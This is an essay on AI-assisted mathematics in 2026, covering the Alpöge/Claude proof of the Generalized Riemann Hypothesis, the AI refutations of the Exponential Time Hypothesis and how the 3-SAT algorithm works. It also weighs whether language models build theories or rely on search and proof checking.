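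On 25 November Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, published a version of the proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis that is about 76,000 lines long, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein had meanwhile begun a guide in the style of classical number theory, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which reduces the difficult part to 13 statements that it does not prove outright. Liu then wrote out the whole proof in about 700 pages, using only results from the published literature, with help from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation but leaves out the hard arithmetic estimate, which uses most of the borrowed theory.

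### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The problem 3-SAT starts with a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C", each involving up to three variables that can be true or false. The question is whether some choice of values satisfies every condition. With n variables there are 2ⁿ choices to try. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that no method could do fundamentally better. In the form given by *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026), their hypothesis is that there is a constant c > 0 such that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time

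2^(cn) · L^O(1)

where L is the length of the list and the second factor stands for any fixed power of it. If c were 0.01, for example, every 100 additional variables would at least double the work in the long run.

Computer scientists used this one assumption to organise a large body of facts. They showed that a fast algorithm for some other problem would yield a fast algorithm for 3-SAT, and concluded that the other problem must be hard. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026), Brunner, Demaine and colleagues estimate that hundreds if not thousands of published results depend on the hypothesis.

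OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted it in October. In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), Anthropic reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, explains how it works:

1. Roughly, the algorithm divides the conditions into K groups and gives each group a table of the values that satisfy it. Each pair of groups shares a string of bits on which they have to agree.
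2. The number of solutions is then Z = Σ ∏ₐ Wₐ, where Wₐ is the entry in group a's table. The product runs over all the groups and the sum over all possible strings.
3. The algorithm replaces the requirement that certain strings agree with an exact sum of positive and negative terms, each of which is cheap to calculate if the groups are combined in the right order.
4. It merges groups and repeats the process on the smaller problem.

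Each additional level of merging squares the number of groups the algorithm can handle and multiplies the exponent in the running time by about 0.71, or 1/√2. Going from 4 groups to 16, 256 and 65,536 doubles log K each time, while the exponent falls to 71%, 50% and 35% of its starting value. It is therefore proportional to 1/√(log K). For 3-SAT in general, the running time comes to

2^O(n · log log n / √(log n))

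The exponent grows more slowly than cn for every c, so the hypothesis is false. But the algorithm is useless in practice. Majdoddin calculates that in one favourable case it would outperform the best earlier methods only at about 2^33,858 conditions. His improvements lower this to about 2^420, which is still far more than the roughly 2^266 atoms in the observable universe.

The algorithm uses established ideas about networks of tables, matrix multiplication and ways of thinning out a list of conditions. Lance Fortnow's blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) reports that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. In November, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published what they call an elementary refutation. *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #SAT* (2026) cites it alongside the two AI papers. So the missing piece here was apparently a fairly short idea that people could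 have found with the tools they had.

Working out what to believe afterwards was more like building a theory. Brunner and colleagues show that an older and weaker assumption, the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, can replace the newer one for much of what it was used for. They prove that the older hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that 3-SAT has no algorithm that runs in time 2^(n^(1−ε)) for any ε > 0. The new algorithms do not contradict this, because they reduce the exponent by less than any fixed power of n.

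The refutation also does not lead to faster algorithms for every hard problem. According to *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026), it does for problems such as Vertex Cover, but apparently not for versions whose solution has to be connected. The natural way to express connection in 3-SAT takes about n log n variables, and the extra factor of log n more than cancels the gain. These facts follow from joining a new result to a theory. Majdoddin uses a known reduction to add another, that the refutations also disprove a separate hypothesis about satisfying as many conditions as possible. Neither AI paper states this.

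### Proving theorems and building theories

The mathematician William Thurston wrote that "the product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." David Bessis (2026) starts from this idea in *The fall of the theorem economy*, which he wrote before any of these proofs. He argues that mathematicians mostly reward people for proving hard theorems, although the hardest and most valuable work is often finding the right definitions.

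Bessis draws his evidence from his own career. In a preprint he never submitted to a journal, he replaced the axioms of a small field called Garside theory with slightly more general ones. He sensed that a certain kind of theorem ought to exist, and had to find a framework in which it was easy to state. Once he had the definitions, the proof took a few pages of fairly ordinary algebra. One of the definitions later helped him solve the famous problem that made his reputation. He thinks the person who found the definitions was the much better mathematician.

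A single career can't show how mathematics works in general, and Bessis grants that research is not always like this. But he clearly describes what a system could lack even if it proved every statement it was given. Proving a theorem means reaching a stated goal with given concepts, while building a theory also means choosing the concepts and deciding which goals are worth having. Riemann supplied the goal for Alpöge and Claude, and Impagliazzo and Paturi did so for the two AI systems in October.

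Solving a problem may make a theory less likely to appear. Bessis once announced a theorem on a conference slide without writing out the proof, and later realised that this had removed anyone else's reason to write one. Terence Tao (2026) raised a similar worry in September about the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. He wrote that the answer would hardly change weather forecasting, and that much of the problem's value therefore lies in the ideas people develop while trying to solve it. A mostly AI-generated solution could spoil the problem as a source of further advances.

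For the Riemann hypothesis, the worry looks less serious than it did when the result was announced. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked it as the least digested of three new results, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected that distilling the ideas would take years. Liu's complete written proof followed within about ten days, but it is 700 pages long and does not yet provide the clarity that Thurston meant.

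### Three explanations of the proofs

People who disagree about the models can explain these results in at least three ways:

- Nobody could get such results without organised knowledge, so the models have it.
- The models use theories that people built, and have not shown that they can build their own.
- Search and checking can do without theories.

The case for search and checking starts from the fact that software can check a proof exactly. Marcus suggested in October that OpenAI's results might come from a method that works only where such checking is possible. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky describes the methods in much the same way but finds them more alarming. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his view in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that the methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including making better AI.

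A proof checker can only reject bad steps, so something else has to propose good ones. If a proof had 1,000 steps with ten plausible options at each, there would be 10^1,000 possible proofs. Chess programs narrow their search with a learned sense of which positions look promising, which nobody would call a theory of chess. Models may narrow their search for proofs in the same way. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, also drew a comparison with chess, calling the problem's solution "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment" (quoted in De Toffoli and Duede, *After Math*, 2026).

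This explanation fits the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis fairly well. The idea was short, the tools were familiar, and a system that tried enough combinations might have come across it. It fits the Riemann hypothesis less well. No checker would suggest that the length of a chain of theta lifts could replace the multiplicity of a zero. To propose this, a system has to connect what multiplicity does in Stepanov's argument with what theta lifts do in a different field, and this looks like reasoning with theories. (Alpöge had already pointed Claude towards Stepanov, so Claude did not have to find the starting point.)

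The models can also do some mathematics without a formal checker. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Masullo had written without AI. Torres reports that within about eight hours, readers had used several AI models to find problems in the draft. It had no Lean version for the models to test. GPT-6 Astra also had no checker when it solved 49 of 50 unpublished physics calculations.

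The size of Alpöge's archive is the best evidence that Claude's knowledge was not well organised. His prose draft with Claude ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Sernau's group discarded over 99% of the lines of code in five days. Somebody who grasped the whole argument would surely have found a shorter route. However, people's first proofs are often clumsy too, and Claude helped to shorten this one. The models may organise knowledge well locally but badly over a very long argument, which would also fit how seldom they found the whole law in the rooms with altered physics.

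Both proofs support the view that the models use theories built by people, as does a September result on the equations for fluids. Tao (2026) called that result a remarkable achievement and explained that Alpöge and Buckmaster, with significant input from AI, had succeeded with an approach that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed. The models had therefore absorbed these theories well enough to extend them, which is nearly all that Marcus and Davis ask for.

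A search for unusual elliptic curves gives clearer evidence of a limit to what AI can do. An elliptic curve is an equation such as y² = x³ − 2, and mathematicians look for solutions that are whole numbers or fractions, such as x = 3 and y = 5. The curve's rank is, roughly, the number of independent solutions needed to generate all the others. Nobody knows whether ranks can be arbitrarily large. Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (November 2026) reports that AI-assisted searches raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32 between August and November, using a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006.

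This ought to be an ideal problem for search, because a computer can confirm that a set of solutions is valid and independent. The searchers still depended on a 20-year-old human technique, which counts against the idea that search can do without theory. It also suggests that the models do not readily invent a better technique when the old one becomes hard to extend, though a few months' work on one problem is weak evidence for a general limit.

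Some of the disagreement is over what counts as building a theory. Einstein took the geometry of curved space from Riemann and other mathematicians, but people still credit him with building a theory. If combining existing concepts in a new way is enough, Claude contributed to building a theory in November. The evidence is much weaker if a theory needs new concepts that other people go on to use.

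### Evidence that could decide between them

Bessis's definitions proved useful when other mathematicians adopted them and eventually wrote a 700-page book on the theory. AI could be tested the same way. If an AI system introduced a definition and mathematicians used it for problems it was not made for, this would be strong evidence that AI can build theories. The evidence would be even stronger if the system had chosen the original problem itself.

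The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis has produced one candidate for a new concept. Majdoddin turned Claude's algorithm into a general model of computation called Signed Network Sums, which includes two older standard methods as special cases. With four tables, the older methods need at least N^4 steps, where N is the number of possible strings shared by each pair of tables. The new model needs about N^3.93 steps with the fastest matrix multiplication available when he wrote. The gain is small, but it shows that the model does not just restate the older methods.

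Credit is harder to assign. Claude models searched the literature, developed the proofs and drafted the text, while Majdoddin posed the research questions and chose among the directions the models proposed. He published the concept on 30 October, too recently to know whether others will take it up.

On 29 November Liu and the company Axiom Math separately used the chain of theta lifts to extend the result to the zeta functions of many other number systems, though they handled the new cases in different ways. A method that works for cases nobody designed it for is beginning to resemble a theory. But these cases are closely related to the original one, and it would mean more if the chain settled a question with no obvious connection to the Riemann hypothesis.

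AI companies could test the role of search by checking their logs, which should show how many ideas a system tried before one worked. A system that relied on search would need a great many attempts and would do much worse without a checker, whereas one with a good theory should often be able to predict which ideas will fail. Researchers could also ask a system to predict which variants of a new method will work, and explain why, before anyone tries to prove that they do.

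Any such test will need repeating. In August, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* reported AI's first major advance on the distribution of primes, and correctly added that neither people nor machines had made progress on the Riemann hypothesis itself. Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis three months later.
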